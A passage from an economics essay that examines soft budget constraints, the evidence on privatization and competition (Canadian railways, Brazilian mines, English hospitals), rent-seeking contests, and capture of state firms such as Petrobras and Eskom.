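Head office could discover the problem by exempting one division from the rule as a trial, but only if it already suspected the rule was wrong. It is often least likely to test its most important rules, such as how it chooses its leaders or what it counts as success. In a market open to newcomers, someone who thinks the established firms are wrong about such things can start another firm without their permission, but inside a single organization that person needs approval from the people whose judgment is in question.

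## What happens when the state owns the firm and will not let it fail?

Many state-owned enterprises have no private owner, no serious rival and no real chance of closing. When one of them performs badly, any of these could be the reason. Selling it to private investors changes the owner but may leave it just as protected from competitors and as likely to be rescued.

### Why a lender rescues a bad project

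The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint in 1976. He emphasized that socialist firms gave little attention to profit because they knew the state would cover their losses. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014), Kornai objects to economists who confine the idea to bailouts of loss-making socialist firms. Evidence from Brazil supports his objection. *Pro- and anti-productivity policies in Brazil* (De Negri and Cavalcante, 2025) describes how the national development bank rescued firms in trouble in the 1980s and the government later helped unproductive firms survive by refinancing their debts to the state.

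Governments have political reasons to rescue firms, such as fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, offered an explanation for rescues that does not depend on politics. Suppose a manager asks a bank for $1 million to start a project. A good project takes a year and returns $1.3 million. A bad one needs a second $1 million and returns $1.5 million at the end of the second year, so it loses $0.5 million overall. The manager knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after it has spent the first million.

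Once the bank has put $1 million into a bad project, stopping the project would lose the whole amount. Spending another $1 million brings back $1.5 million and cuts the total loss to $0.5 million, so the bank funds it again.

The bank would like to deter bad projects by threatening to stop them. Suppose the manager of a bad project gains money or reputation if she finishes it, but regrets having started if the bank closes it halfway. She would never apply for funding if she believed the threat, but she can work out that stopping the project would cost the bank half a million, so she applies. Putting the threat in the contract doesn't help, because after a year both sides would gain by abandoning the contract. Even a threat of prison is weak if the bank needs her to finish the work.

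Each of the bank's decisions is right at the time, and none comes from carelessness or corruption. Dewatripont and Maskin therefore regard soft budgets as normal and ask what could make a budget hard.

A government that cares about more than profit has an even softer budget. Suppose the second million would return only $0.8 million. A bank would stop the project, but a ministry that also counted a $0.3 million benefit to the manager would value finishing at $1.1 million and carry on. Good intentions can therefore make the problem worse by giving the owner another reason to continue. Dewatripont and Maskin note, however, that it is debatable whether the manager's private benefit should count in full.

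### What changes when the money runs out

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the money among several lenders. Suppose a finished bad project returns $3 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Close supervision by the first lender costs $1.2 million and raises the chance of success from 30 to 90 percent. A lender with plenty of money will supervise, because doing so raises the expected return by $1.8 million, which is more than it costs. After paying for supervision, the lender expects 0.9 × 3 − 1.2 = $1.5 million, as in the earlier example.

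Now suppose the first bank has only $1 million and must ask another bank for the rest. The second bank cannot see how closely the first has supervised. If it trusted the first bank, it would ask for about $1.11 million in the event of success, which would return its $1 million on average. The first bank would keep the other $1.89 million. Supervision would then be worth 0.6 × $1.89 million, or about $1.13 million, to the first bank, less than it costs.

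The first bank therefore won't supervise, and the second bank knows this. Without supervision, the expected return is only $0.9 million, so nobody will lend the second million. The manager expects this and never applies. Splitting the lending between two banks weakens supervision, which makes the threat to refuse the second million believable.

The next table shows a lender's profit on ten applications, depending on how many are bad. The lender makes $0.3 million on each good project and loses $0.5 million on each bad one that it finances.

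| Bad projects among ten applications | Profit if the lender always rescues, $ million | Profit if managers believe the threat to stop, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | −1.8 | 1.2 |

If the share of bad projects stays the same, a soft budget causes a steady loss rather than drift. But the share could rise as more managers learn that the state will always fund them. A commercial bank would have to stop lending once nearly four in ten applications were bad, while a state could keep lending if it could cover the loss from taxes.

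In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, whether budgets are soft depends on how much cash a lender has to spare, not on its size. They suggest that budgets are soft in a centralized economy because the center can print money to refinance projects. They also mention the related idea that rescues become harder to arrange when more creditors have to agree.

Hard budgets can also discourage profitable slow projects. Suppose good managers could instead choose a slow project that takes $1 million in each of two years and returns $2.8 million. A manager who doubts that the second million will come won't start it, so lenders with no money to spare tend to get the quick project. A single rich lender that financed seven slow projects and three bad ones would gain $0.8 million on each slow one and lose $0.5 million on each bad one. It would make $4.1 million in total, about twice what its cautious rivals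 make in the table. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might help explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied more on long relationships with banks, seemed less focused on quick returns than American and British ones.

A soft budget is therefore most harmful where bad projects are common and good ones pay off quickly. The model doesn't estimate how often those conditions hold, and it compares ways of lending rather than kinds of owner. A state could have a hard budget if it had to borrow from skeptical creditors, and a private company could have a soft one if a government considered it too important to fail.

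### What happened after governments sold

From the 1980s onward, governments around the world sold thousands of state-owned enterprises. In *From State to Market* (2001), William Megginson and Jeffry Netter surveyed the research and found that firms almost always became more efficient and profitable after privatization. They also concluded that private firms generally outperform comparable state-owned ones.

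A new owner can raise a firm's profit by reducing waste, but also by raising prices or cutting wages. Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes tried to separate these effects in *The Benefits of Privatization* (1999), a study of all 218 nonfinancial firms that Mexico privatized between 1983 and 1991. Operating profit rose by 24 percentage points as a share of sales. They attributed about 10 percent of that gain to higher prices, 33 percent to transfers from laid-off workers, and the remaining 57 percent, or nearly 14 percentage points, to higher productivity. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from less waste, but a large part was income transferred from customers and workers.

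Mexico was also opening its economy to foreign trade in those years. La Porta and López-de-Silanes compared the privatized firms with private ones in the same industries, which removes the effect of changes that affected both equally. But protected state firms may have had more slack to lose when imports arrived. If so, some of the improvement attributed to the new owners would be due to foreign competition.

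Governments also choose which firms to sell, and they have good reason to start with the ones investors want. Suppose a firm's productivity is growing by 3 percent a year, while others in its industry manage 1 percent, and the government sells it halfway through a ten-year period. Its average productivity over the last five years will be about 15 percent higher than over the first five, compared with 5 percent for the others. Even if the sale changed nothing, it will appear to have raised productivity by about 10 percent.

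*Does Privatization Raise Productivity?* (Brown, Earle and Telegdy, 2005) studied four former communist economies, using data on nearly every manufacturing firm that had started out state-owned. After adjusting for permanent differences between firms and for fluctuations in each industry, it estimated that selling a majority stake raised total factor productivity by about 28 percent in Romania, 22 percent in Hungary and 3 percent in Ukraine. The version published in 2006 also allowed each firm to have its own trend. Those estimates fell to about 15, 8 and 2 percent, and the estimate for Russia was a decline of 3 percent.

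The 2006 figures are the better guide because they don't count growth that was already under way. By these estimates, private ownership appears to raise productivity modestly on average, but not reliably. Sales to foreign investors raised it by 18 to 35 percent, perhaps because these buyers brought better methods and could not easily turn to the local government for help. Since the gains depended so much on the buyer, private ownership alone cannot explain the larger ones.

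Broad comparisons of state and private firms give larger estimates but reveal less about causes. The International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Monitor* of April 2020 put the productivity of state-owned enterprises about a third below that of private firms, in a sample of around a million firms from 109 countries. Governments often own firms that nobody else wants, and require some to provide services at a loss. The gap also varied widely from place to place, and state firms did far better in countries with little corruption. But those countries also tend to be richer, with more productive firms of every kind.

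### A state railroad with a private rival

Canada had two major railroads for most of the twentieth century. Canadian Pacific (CP) was private, and Canadian National (CN) belonged to the government, which had assembled it from failing private railroads around the end of the First World War and was unlikely to let it close. The two did the same kind of work, and in 1981 they together employed nearly nine-tenths of Canada's railroad workers.

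Caves and Christensen (1980), in *The Relative Efficiency of Public and Private Firms in a Competitive Environment*, compared the productivity of the state-owned Canadian National (CN) and the private Canadian Pacific (CP) after the Second World War. Economists who stressed property rights expected the state railroad to do worse, since no private owner would profit from improving it. Caves and Christensen found no evidence that it did. They estimated that CN's total factor productivity grew by 3.1 percent a year from 1956 to 1975, compared with 2.7 percent for CP.

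Roy and Cofsky (1985), in *An Empirical Investigation for Canadian Class I Railways of Both Performance*, repeated the exercise with different measures and extended it to 1981. They calculated each railroad's productivity growth by subtracting the growth of its inputs (track, equipment, labor, fuel and materials) from the growth of its output (freight and passenger services).

| Period | Productivity growth at CN, percent a year | Productivity growth at CP, percent a year |
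|---|---|---|
| 1956–1975 | 3.89 | 3.99 |
| 1975–1981 | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| 1956–1981 | 3.25 | 3.09 |

Over the whole 25 years, the difference adds up to about 4 percent in CN's favor. Roy and Cofsky did not consider it significant and doubted that anyone could attribute it to ownership.

Roy and Cofsky also tried adjusting for economies of scale, using a cost function they had estimated from the two railroads' records. This raised CN's productivity growth to 9.8 percent a year, against 3.8 percent for CP. At that rate CN would have become more than ten times as productive in 25 years, which is hard to believe. They rejected the adjustment because it confused the effects of scale with changes in how railroads worked. The result shows how much such estimates can depend on method, though none of their versions puts CN clearly behind.

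Equal growth would be less impressive if CP had also been badly run, but a comparison with American railroads suggests that it was not. Caves, Christensen and Swanson (1981), in *Economic Performance in Regulated and Unregulated Environments*, found that productivity grew much faster on Canadian railroads than on American ones, and reached a higher level even though natural conditions favored the Americans. The American railroads were mostly private, but regulators controlled them much more tightly. Freedom to set prices and drop unprofitable services may therefore have mattered more than ownership.

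Caves and Christensen concluded that the benefits of competition had overcome any tendency of public ownership to cause inefficiency. That is plausible, but their comparison can't establish it, because there was no Canadian National without a rival. The rivalry was also fairly mild. According to *Productivity in the North American Rail Industry*, the two railroads could legally quote freight rates jointly until 1987.

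Even so, the government and CN's managers could compare CN's results every year with those of CP, a private company that worked with the same weather, wages and freight.

CN's owner would probably have rescued it, yet in 25 years CN did not fall behind CP, its private rival. A firm whose survival is guaranteed therefore doesn't inevitably drift into decline. We can't tell from the Canadian record whether CN would have kept up without CP.

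### The Brazilian mines that nobody sold

Brazil's iron ore industry offers a different kind of test because the state sold some mines while others had always been private. Schmitz and Teixeira (2004) followed both groups in *Privatization's Impact on Private Productivity*. State-owned firms produced about 60 percent of the ore. Labor productivity in the industry rose little before 1989. Galdon Sanchez and Schmitz noted that its mines were in no danger of closing in that period.

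In the 1990s Brazil privatized the state firms, and their labor productivity roughly doubled. Productivity also roughly doubled at the private firms, although their owners had not changed.

This shows a weakness in the usual way of measuring privatization's effect. Suppose the state and private mines both start at 100 tons per worker and end at 200. An economist who treats the private mines as a control group will subtract their gain of 100 from the state mines' gain of 100 and conclude that privatization did nothing. But if selling the state mines also forced the private ones to improve, privatization raised output by up to 100 tons per worker in both groups. Schmitz and Teixeira argue that earlier studies missed such gains because they looked only at the firms the government had sold.

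The private mines had competed with a large state-owned company that was under little pressure to cut its costs. When that company prepared for privatization, the private mines faced the prospect of lower prices and stronger competition for customers. Their owners could also compare them with a company that was improving fast. Under either explanation, private ownership had not been enough to make these mines efficient while their main rival was slack.

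The two groups may also have improved for a reason unrelated to the sales. A general recovery can't explain the improvement, because De Negri and Cavalcante show that output per hour in Brazil grew by only 0.49 percent a year in the 1990s, while doubling in ten years takes about 7 percent a year. But Brazil also reduced some barriers to imports in that decade, which may have made foreign mining machinery cheaper for both groups. The case is therefore strong evidence that a large gain did not require a change of owner, but weaker evidence that privatizing other firms caused the gain.

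Petrobras, whose productivity also rose sharply after 1994, fits the same pattern, since it stayed in state hands throughout.

### Hospitals and ministries

English public hospitals are better evidence on the effect of rivals than railroads or mines, because the same government owns them all and patients can go to another hospital if one is near enough. Simply comparing areas that have many hospitals with areas that have few would be misleading, because areas with many hospitals tend to be cities, which differ from the countryside in other ways, and because a well-run hospital may have caused a weaker neighbor to close.

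Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen found a way around this problem in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015). Governments lose votes when they close hospitals, so they rarely closed them in districts where they expected a close election. Those districts kept more hospitals than others for a reason unrelated to how well the hospitals were run. Bloom and his colleagues used this difference to estimate how having one more rival nearby affects a hospital's management quality, which they scored by interviewing managers.

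An additional rival raised management quality by 0.4 standard deviations and survival after heart attacks by 9.7 percent. These are large effects for organizations with no shareholders. They also suggest that competition can improve management even when there is little danger of closure. In districts with close elections, politicians' fear of losing votes protected all the hospitals, so each had more rivals but was less likely to close. These hospitals were better run, although they should have been worse run if safety from closure were what made managers careless.

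Politicians may have favored hospitals in these districts in other ways, such as by giving them more money. Bloom and his colleagues checked for such hidden help, and their results held up. The study also looked at adding a rival where patients already had some choice, so it can't show how badly a country's only hospital would be run.

State ownership can also cause harm that rivals would do little to fix, because ministries interfere. From the late 1990s, India's government gave the boards of some state-owned enterprises more freedom to invest and form joint ventures without asking a ministry first. In *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes*, Namrata Kala compared firms before and after they received this freedom and found that profits rose even though the state remained the owner. Firms had to meet performance standards to qualify, so the government was again choosing stronger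 firms. Comparing the same firms over time reduces that problem but may not remove it.

Her result is evidence that slack managers are only part of the trouble with state firms. Managers who wanted only a quiet life would have done nothing with the extra freedom, or would have used it to make themselves more comfortable. These managers seem to have had profitable ideas that they could not carry out before. So part of the poor performance of state firms may come from the officials above the managers, who are slow to approve decisions and gain little when those decisions turn out well.

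### Ownership, rivals and guaranteed survival

Ownership by itself seems to explain the least. Once Brown and his colleagues allowed for trends that existed before the sales, the average effect of privatization ranged from a small loss to a gain of about 15 percent. State-owned CN kept pace with a private railroad for decades. In Brazil, productivity at private mines stagnated and then doubled without a change of ownership. Ownership still affects who can interfere with a firm and whether its managers expect a rescue, which may be why foreign buyers achieved so much.

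The evidence that rivals help is better. The hospital study holds ownership constant and has the most convincing design in this group, while the Canadian and Brazilian cases support the same conclusion with weaker designs. The evidence doesn't show whether a rival helps mainly by taking customers or by giving the owner something to compare with. Comparison may be a large part of it, since the two Canadian railroads could legally agree on rates for most of the period.

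Guaranteed survival is the hardest of the three to isolate, because governments seldom withdraw it without changing something else. The largest gains came when survival was in doubt, as in the iron mines around the Great Lakes. But English hospitals improved when they had rivals, even though politics protected them, and CN kept up with its rival although its owner was unlikely to abandon it. Guaranteed survival therefore probably does most of its harm when nothing else exposes failure. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the lender recognizes a bad project after a year and rescues it anyway. An owner with nothing to compare the project with may not recognize that it is bad, and will then keep funding it without knowing there is a decision to make.

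## Who captures the surplus, and do the organization's aims change with them?

An organization can waste a great deal and still be trying to do what its founders intended. But the people who receive its surplus may also come to decide what the organization is for. How far they can do so depends partly on how much of the surplus is used up in competing for it.

### What people will spend to win a rent

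By the early 1960s, economists' estimates of the losses from monopolies and tariffs were so small that Robert Mundell warned someone would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important." Tullock (2008), in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, a reprint of his 1967 article, quoted the warning and argued that the estimates left out the resources people use up trying to get monopoly profit. Monopoly profit is a transfer, like theft. A theft only moves wealth from victim to thief, but thieves spend time on stealing and householders buy locks. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* calls him the earliest modern economist to discover rent-seeking, which Anne Krueger later named.

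In the ferry example, the high fare costs the community $50 a week in lost crossings and gives the owner a weekly rent of $900. If the county decides who may run the ferry, applicants could spend up to $900 a week on lawyers' and lobbyists' time to get the license. The total loss could then reach $950 a week, 19 times the loss from the high fare alone.

Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, assumed that competition for a monopoly uses up the whole rent. Suppose ten firms have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth $1 million. Each will spend up to $100,000, so together they spend the full million. The winner's accounts show a large profit and a legal bill of only $100,000, because the nine losing firms spent the other $900,000. Posner thought this helped explain why economists had overlooked the cost.

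He also pointed to American airlines, whose regulator kept fares above cost. The airlines competed by offering better service until their costs rose to match the fares. Passengers got something for that money, so not all of it was waste. Using figures he admitted were crude, Posner put the cost of such regulation at 1.7 percent of national product, compared with 0.6 percent for monopoly in manufacturing and mining.

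In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), Krueger described how businesses in developing countries competed for import licenses. Where a government gave out licenses in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could gain by building a plant and leaving it idle. Where officials had discretion, firms moved to the capital or hired the officials' relatives. She estimated that rents of all kinds equaled 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licenses alone equaled about 15 percent of Turkey's national product in 1968.

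These figures are the value of the prizes, not what people spent to win them. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) argues that writers often confuse the two, and that Krueger's method gives only an upper bound on rent-seeking. In *Rent Seeking in India* (1984), Mohammad and Whalley estimated the cost at 30 to 45 percent of India's national product in 1980–81 by assuming that it equals the value of the rents. If contestants typically spent half the value of each prize, the cost would be 15 to 22 percent.

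Krueger and Posner both argued that bribes do harm that this accounting misses by treating them only as transfers of money. People will compete for jobs in which they can collect bribes. They may study for degrees they would not otherwise want, or stay unemployed while they wait for a government post.

### How much is left for the winner?

Contest theory gives a way to calculate how much of a rent people spend. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, contrasts it with the economics of trade between people whose property rights are already settled. In the standard contest, each contestant's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. If he spends x and the others together spend X, his expected gain from a rent of R is

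R × x / (x + X) − x

If a contestant spends x on winning a prize worth R and his rivals spend X in total, another dollar raises his expected winnings by R × X / (x + X)². He stops spending when that gain falls to one dollar. With n equal contestants, X = (n − 1) × x, so each spends R × (n − 1)/n² and together they spend R × (n − 1)/n.

Suppose the prize is the ferry's $900 weekly rent, with spending also counted by the week.

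| Equal contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Share of the rent spent | Left for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | 0% | $900 |
| 2 | $225 | $450 | 50% | $675 |
| 3 | $200 | $600 | 67% | $700 |
| 10 | $81 | $810 | 90% | $819 |

With two contestants, each spends $225 for an even chance of winning $900, so each expects to gain $225. If one raised his spending to $325, he would win 59 percent of the time but expect to gain only about $207.

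The last column matters most for the organization's aims. Posner argued that a monopolist has no spare money for social causes, because winning the monopoly cost as much as it will earn. He allowed that uncertainty would weaken this argument, and in this contest the argument nearly fails. When ten contestants together spend 90 percent of the rent, the losers bear most of the cost and the winner keeps 91 percent of the rent. So heavy rent-seeking can waste most of a rent's value to society and still leave the winner plenty to spend as it likes.

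The formula fails if spending matters less or more than the standard contest assumes. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* gives a general version, in which a contestant's chance of winning is his spending raised to a power, divided by the sum of all contestants' spending raised to that power. If the power is one half, so that luck or merit counts for more, ten contestants together spend only 45 percent of the rent. If it is high enough, the formula predicts that they spend more than the rent is worth, which early writers thought possible. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, showed that contestants who calculate correctly never overspend on average, because anyone who expected to lose money would stay out. They can still overspend in a particular contest, since none of them knows what the others will spend.

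Contestants may also be unequal. If each dollar an insider spends on lobbying counts as much as three from an outsider, each of them will spend about $169 on the ferry license, and together they will use up 37.5 percent of the rent instead of half. The insider will win three times out of four. *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption* (2018) attributes such an advantage to political insiders, who can change rules more cheaply than others and can collect money by threatening to restrict access to permits. An organization with little visible lobbying may therefore be in worse condition than one with a lot, if one group controls the surplus so firmly that nobody tries to contest it.

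### What insiders buy with the surplus

Gary Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that employers can spend money to indulge a prejudice. Suppose an employer can hire men at $20 an hour or equally good women at $16. If he refuses to hire women, he pays $4 an hour for his preference. If competition leaves him a margin of $1 an hour, he will lose money and probably go out of business. A monopolist with a margin of $6 can afford the $4 indefinitely. Alchian and Kessel's argument implies that such discrimination is even more likely in a regulated monopoly, because its managers may have no other way to enjoy the profit.

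American banking offered a good test because states had long protected their banks with limits on new branches and on ownership by out-of-state banks, then removed them at different times, mostly between the 1970s and the early 1990s. In *The Division of Spoils* (2001), Sandra Black and Philip Strahan used the different dates to compare wages before and after deregulation. Men's wages in banking fell by about 12 percent and women's by about 3 percent, so if women had been earning 60 cents for every dollar a man earned, they would have earned about 66 cents afterwards. Women's share of managerial jobs also rose.

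Protected banks therefore seem to have shared their rents mainly with men. Part of the pay difference could have another cause, such as men holding the jobs with the most bargaining power, but that would not explain why more women became managers. In an earlier study, Orley Ashenfelter and Timothy Hannan similarly found that banks in more concentrated local markets employed a smaller share of women, although comparing places provides weaker evidence than observing a change over time.

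In the banking study, protection from competition let bankers act on prejudices they already had, at the expense of shareholders and customers. Nothing in the study suggests that protection made them more prejudiced. An organization's conduct can therefore move away from its stated aim even if the values of the people who run it don't change.

In *Managerial Discretion and Business Behavior* (1963), Oliver Williamson assumed that managers want staff, perks and money to invest as they please, as well as an acceptable profit. He found that top executives were paid more in concentrated industries that were hard to enter. Franklin Edwards tested the theory on banks in 1977 and found that those in more concentrated markets spent more on staff than a profit-maximizing firm would.

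The evidence on staff did not hold up well. Michael Smirlock and William Marshall reported in 1983 that the relationship between concentration and staff spending disappeared once they controlled for bank size. The managers protected by the takeover laws of the 1980s did not expand their companies, which is also hard to reconcile with Williamson's theory. How managers use a surplus seems to depend on what they happen to want, and economists have been poor at predicting that.

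### Jobs for supporters

Politicians who control a firm may want it to provide jobs for voters. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modeled the bargain between such politicians and the firm's managers in *Politicians and Firms* (1994). Suppose a state firm could hire 100 people it doesn't need for $3 million a year, and the votes this wins are worth $1 million to the minister. He would not pay $3 million of his own money for them. But if he loses support worth only $500,000 by taking the money from taxpayers, he will offer it to the firm as a subsidy, and the managers will have no reason to refuse.

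Selling a state-owned firm makes it more expensive for a minister to influence hiring, because the minister can no longer order it. But Shleifer and Vishny found that if politicians and managers can bribe each other without limit, the firm will hire the same number of people whoever controls it, and control will affect only who pays whom.

Anna Menozzi, María Gutiérrez Urtiaga and Davide Vannoni (2012) studied the boards of 114 local utilities in Italy. They found that utilities with more politically connected directors employed more people and performed worse. Politicians may have preferred to sit on the boards of large utilities that were already overstaffed, so it's unclear which caused which.

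Close elections avoid that problem, because a party that barely wins is much like one that barely loses. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (2020), by Emanuele Colonnelli, Mounu Prem and Edoardo Teso, compared supporters of narrow winners and narrow losers in Brazilian local elections. The winners' supporters were much more likely to get public jobs, and political connections led to less competent hires. The study covered local governments rather than firms, but it is good evidence that a winning party can favor loyalty over ability when nobody outside it controls hiring.

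Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, sees the same displacement across the Chinese economy. He argues that the state increasingly steers licenses, credit and contracts to politically reliable conglomerates, and that officials chase crude targets such as patent counts, which fills the registry with low-value filings. His essay covers a whole country and doesn't test these claims, and Brazil's state oil company shows that political loyalty need not replace technical skill.

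### Petrobras: able engineers and party money

Petrobras became much more productive between 1994 and 2000, and afterwards it remained good at finding oil. Lima-de-Oliveira (2015), in *Petrobras*, counts more patents at the company than at any of the six other national oil companies in his comparison. In 2007 Petrobras announced the discovery of an oil province beneath a layer of salt off the Brazilian coast. Early estimates were as high as 70 billion barrels, compared with Brazil's reserves of 12.6 billion at the time.

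By then, people inside Petrobras had been running a kickback scheme for about three years. A cartel of construction companies agreed which of them would win each contract. The winner overcharged Petrobras and paid bribes worth 1 to 3 percent of the contract's value.

The scheme depended on control over promotion. After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president in 2003, the parties in his coalition gained the power to choose the company's senior managers. With few exceptions, they chose career employees who had joined by competitive examination, so to outsiders the company still seemed to be run by professionals. But an engineer who wanted to become a director needed a party to sponsor him, and he repaid the party by collecting bribes.

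Paulo Roberto Costa, for example, had joined Petrobras in 1977 as a mechanical engineer and was head of refining from 2004 to 2012. By his account to prosecutors, a typical $100 million contract in his division produced $3 million in bribes. The ruling Workers' Party received $2 million and the party that sponsored him received $600,000. He and a money launderer shared $200,000, and another $200,000 paid for the laundering. If he told the truth, 87 percent of the money went to parties. But he was bargaining for a shorter sentence and had reason to understate his own share, and Pedro Barusco, a senior manager in the engineering division, had collected $100 million for himself.

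In its settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2018), Petrobras accepted a statement of facts that puts the corrupt payments at more than $2 billion, with over half going to politicians and parties. According to the statement, a government minister pressed an executive around 2007 to deal with a campaign debt of about R$50 million that the minister's party owed to a bank. The executive and a colleague gave a contract, without competitive bidding, to a ship operator affiliated with the bank, although the operator was not the best qualified. Neither took a bribe on that contract, so greed alone doesn't explain it. The executive owed his position to a political party and may have been protecting his job, but the decision served the party's purposes rather than the company's.

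Sérgio Machado, a former senator who ran Petrobras's shipping subsidiary, told prosecutors that he had tried to get the best quality and price from contractors while also getting the largest possible bribes for the politicians behind his appointment. When the owners of a shipyard offered more bribes if Petrobras would absorb their losses, he refused. He was competent but corrupt, and his competence helped the scheme because an efficient company had more money to take.

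Bribes were lower where outsiders could check the price. In Barusco's spreadsheet of 88 large projects, Lima-de-Oliveira found an average bribe of about 1.6 percent on refineries, pipelines and other construction, but only about 1 percent on oil platforms and similar equipment. Platforms have an international market price, and foreign partners often shared in the investment. Construction projects differ so much that it is hard to say what one ought to cost. The comparison fits the yardstick argument well, but it includes only 12 contracts for platforms and similar equipment, and Barusco's list leaves out projects handled by other divisions.

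Petrobras lost more on refineries and cheap fuel than on bribes. The government pressed it to build refineries in states governed by its allies. The company rushed one of them, Abreu e Lima, to have part of it ready two months before the 2010 election, and invited bids before engineers had finished the design. The cost rose from a budgeted $2.5 billion to $18.5 billion, and the refinery opened with half its planned capacity. In its 2014 accounts, Petrobras wrote down the value of its refineries by about $10 billion. It also sold fuel below international prices for much of 2012 to 2014, and raised prices only after the 2014 election. Petrobras estimated that the cheap fuel cost it about $35 billion, though it had charged more than the international price for the three years before.

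Whether cheap fuel counts as capture is debatable. A state may reasonably want its oil company to help drivers or hold down inflation. But Petrobras also had private shareholders, and since 2002 its prices were supposed to follow the international market. Leaked records of board meetings show that the government's appointees disagreed with employees and with representatives of minority investors. Whether the company had abandoned its aims depends on whose version of them one accepts.

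The loss of rivals cannot by itself explain the corruption either. Petrobras had lost its legal monopoly before the scheme began, although it still produced 85 percent of Brazil's oil and gas in 2014 and had no serious domestic competitor in refining. Under the military government of 1964 to 1985, when its monopoly was secure, the generals largely protected it from patronage. Lima-de-Oliveira's explanation is that Brazil had little oil then, so the company had to become good at finding it before there was much to steal. The corruption came after production had grown and the parties had gained control of appointments. Success can therefore expose an organization to capture by making it more valuable to control.

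Some members of Petrobras's board knew that contractors were involved in corruption and did nothing, and two helped a major contractor bribe politicians. One executive directed a payment to stop a parliamentary inquiry. This happened even though the company had safeguards that looked adequate, including a New York share listing, outside auditors and independent directors. Petrobras agreed to penalties of $853.2 million and replaced both its board of directors and its executive board, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's settlement announcement, *Petróleo Brasileiro S.A*.

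### Eskom: when competence goes too

Eskom, the state company that generates most of South Africa's electricity, lost its reliability and its integrity. A judicial inquiry led by Raymond Zondo concluded in its 2022 report on Eskom that the Gupta family and its associates had captured the company with the help of President Jacob Zuma. Zuma and the Guptas deny wrongdoing, and the inquiry's findings are not criminal convictions.

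The commission traced the capture to appointments. In March 2015, Eskom's board suspended four senior executives, and the commission found that it did so to make room for people who would cooperate with the Guptas. Eskom then refused to pay Glencore, the owner of a struggling coal mine, a better price for its coal, and pursued Glencore for a penalty of more than R2 billion. When a Gupta company set out to buy the mine and was short of money for the purchase, Eskom paid the company about R659 million in advance for coal. The commission put the value of Eskom contracts tainted by state capture at about R14.7 billion.

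Other insiders had benefited earlier. In the 2000s the Japanese company Hitachi sold a quarter of its South African subsidiary to a front company for the ruling African National Congress, and the subsidiary won contracts to supply boilers for two large Eskom power stations. In 2015 Hitachi paid $19 million to settle American charges over the arrangement, without admitting or denying them. The beneficiaries changed from the party's front company to a family close to the president, but the method of steering contracts stayed much the same.

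Capture does not explain all of Eskom's decline. Nationwide power cuts began in late 2007, well before the 2015 suspensions, after the government had delayed building new power stations. Old equipment and poor maintenance also contributed to later cuts, and corruption probably made these problems worse but did not create them.

Eskom has since partly recovered. It had to cut power on 13 days in the year to March 2025, down from 329 the year before, and made a profit of about R16 billion after a loss of R55 billion. The profit is weaker evidence of recovery, because customers were paying higher prices and the government was taking over more than R200 billion of Eskom's debt. Dan Marokane, one of the four executives suspended in 2015, had returned as chief executive in 2024. His return suggests that capture can be reversed if competent people survive it and someone outside has the power to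 bring them back.

### Which way do aims move?

The evidence fits an organization's aims shifting toward the interests of whoever has power over it better than it fits random drift. When banks lost their protection from competition, pay and promotion both moved in women's favor. If the protected banks' aims had drifted at random, some would have favored men and others women, and the average would have changed little when protection ended. At Petrobras and Eskom, the money went to people whom investigators could name and whose interests were easy to understand. These people could appoint or remove managers, or were close to those who could. In the iron mines, the union and the local towns could claim part of the rent because the mines could not operate without them.

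That evidence is somewhat biased. Police and judges trace money, so they are likely to find changes that made somebody rich. Few people would investigate an organization whose aims had changed in a way that profited nobody.

Much of this change is also not drift in the strict sense, since individuals decided on each bribe and each appointment. But probably nobody decided on the overall result. A director who collected money for his party's next campaign may not have intended to make party finance one of the main purposes of an oil company.

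Hardly any of this research measures values directly. Black and Strahan inferred bankers' preferences from wages, Edwards inferred managers' preferences from staff costs, and the studies of patronage counted jobs. None of them asked people what they thought their organization was for, or asked again ten years later. Testimony such as Machado's comes closer, but it exists only because of a prosecution. If pay, staffing and contracts stayed the same, a slow change in what employees sincerely believed they ought to do might not show up in any of these measures.

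## What does competition damage that protection preserves?

Insiders at protected banks and state companies spent the surplus on people they favored and on political parties. But a surplus can also pay for honesty, caution and research that takes decades, and competition may take that money away.

### When scruples cost money

In Becker's theory, a monopolist can afford to discriminate because he has profit to spare. For the same reason, he can afford to act on a scruple, such as by refusing to hire children who would work for less than adults.

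In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) builds on Becker to argue that people often blame greed for conduct that competition causes. He treats ethical behavior as a normal good, which people choose more of as their income rises. When rivals cut costs by behaving badly, for example by using child labor, prices fall and so does an owner's income. The owner then behaves less ethically, even if his opinion of child labor hasn't changed.

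Shleifer applied the argument to child labor, corruption, executive pay, misleading company accounts and the commercial ventures of universities. Corruption shows the mechanism most clearly. An importer who pays a $4 bribe to escape a $10 tariff can undercut everyone who pays the tariff, so his competitors must bribe too or lose business. If he instead has to pay a bribe for a permit he was already entitled to, the bribe only raises his costs, so he has a reason to report the official.

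Shleifer also thought that moral persuasion works best on organizations with rents, such as Nike or the richest universities. He expected competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for good behavior. That may be true of whole economies, but it doesn't help a firm that has to match a bribe this year. Shleifer supported his argument with examples and did not measure how large the effect is.

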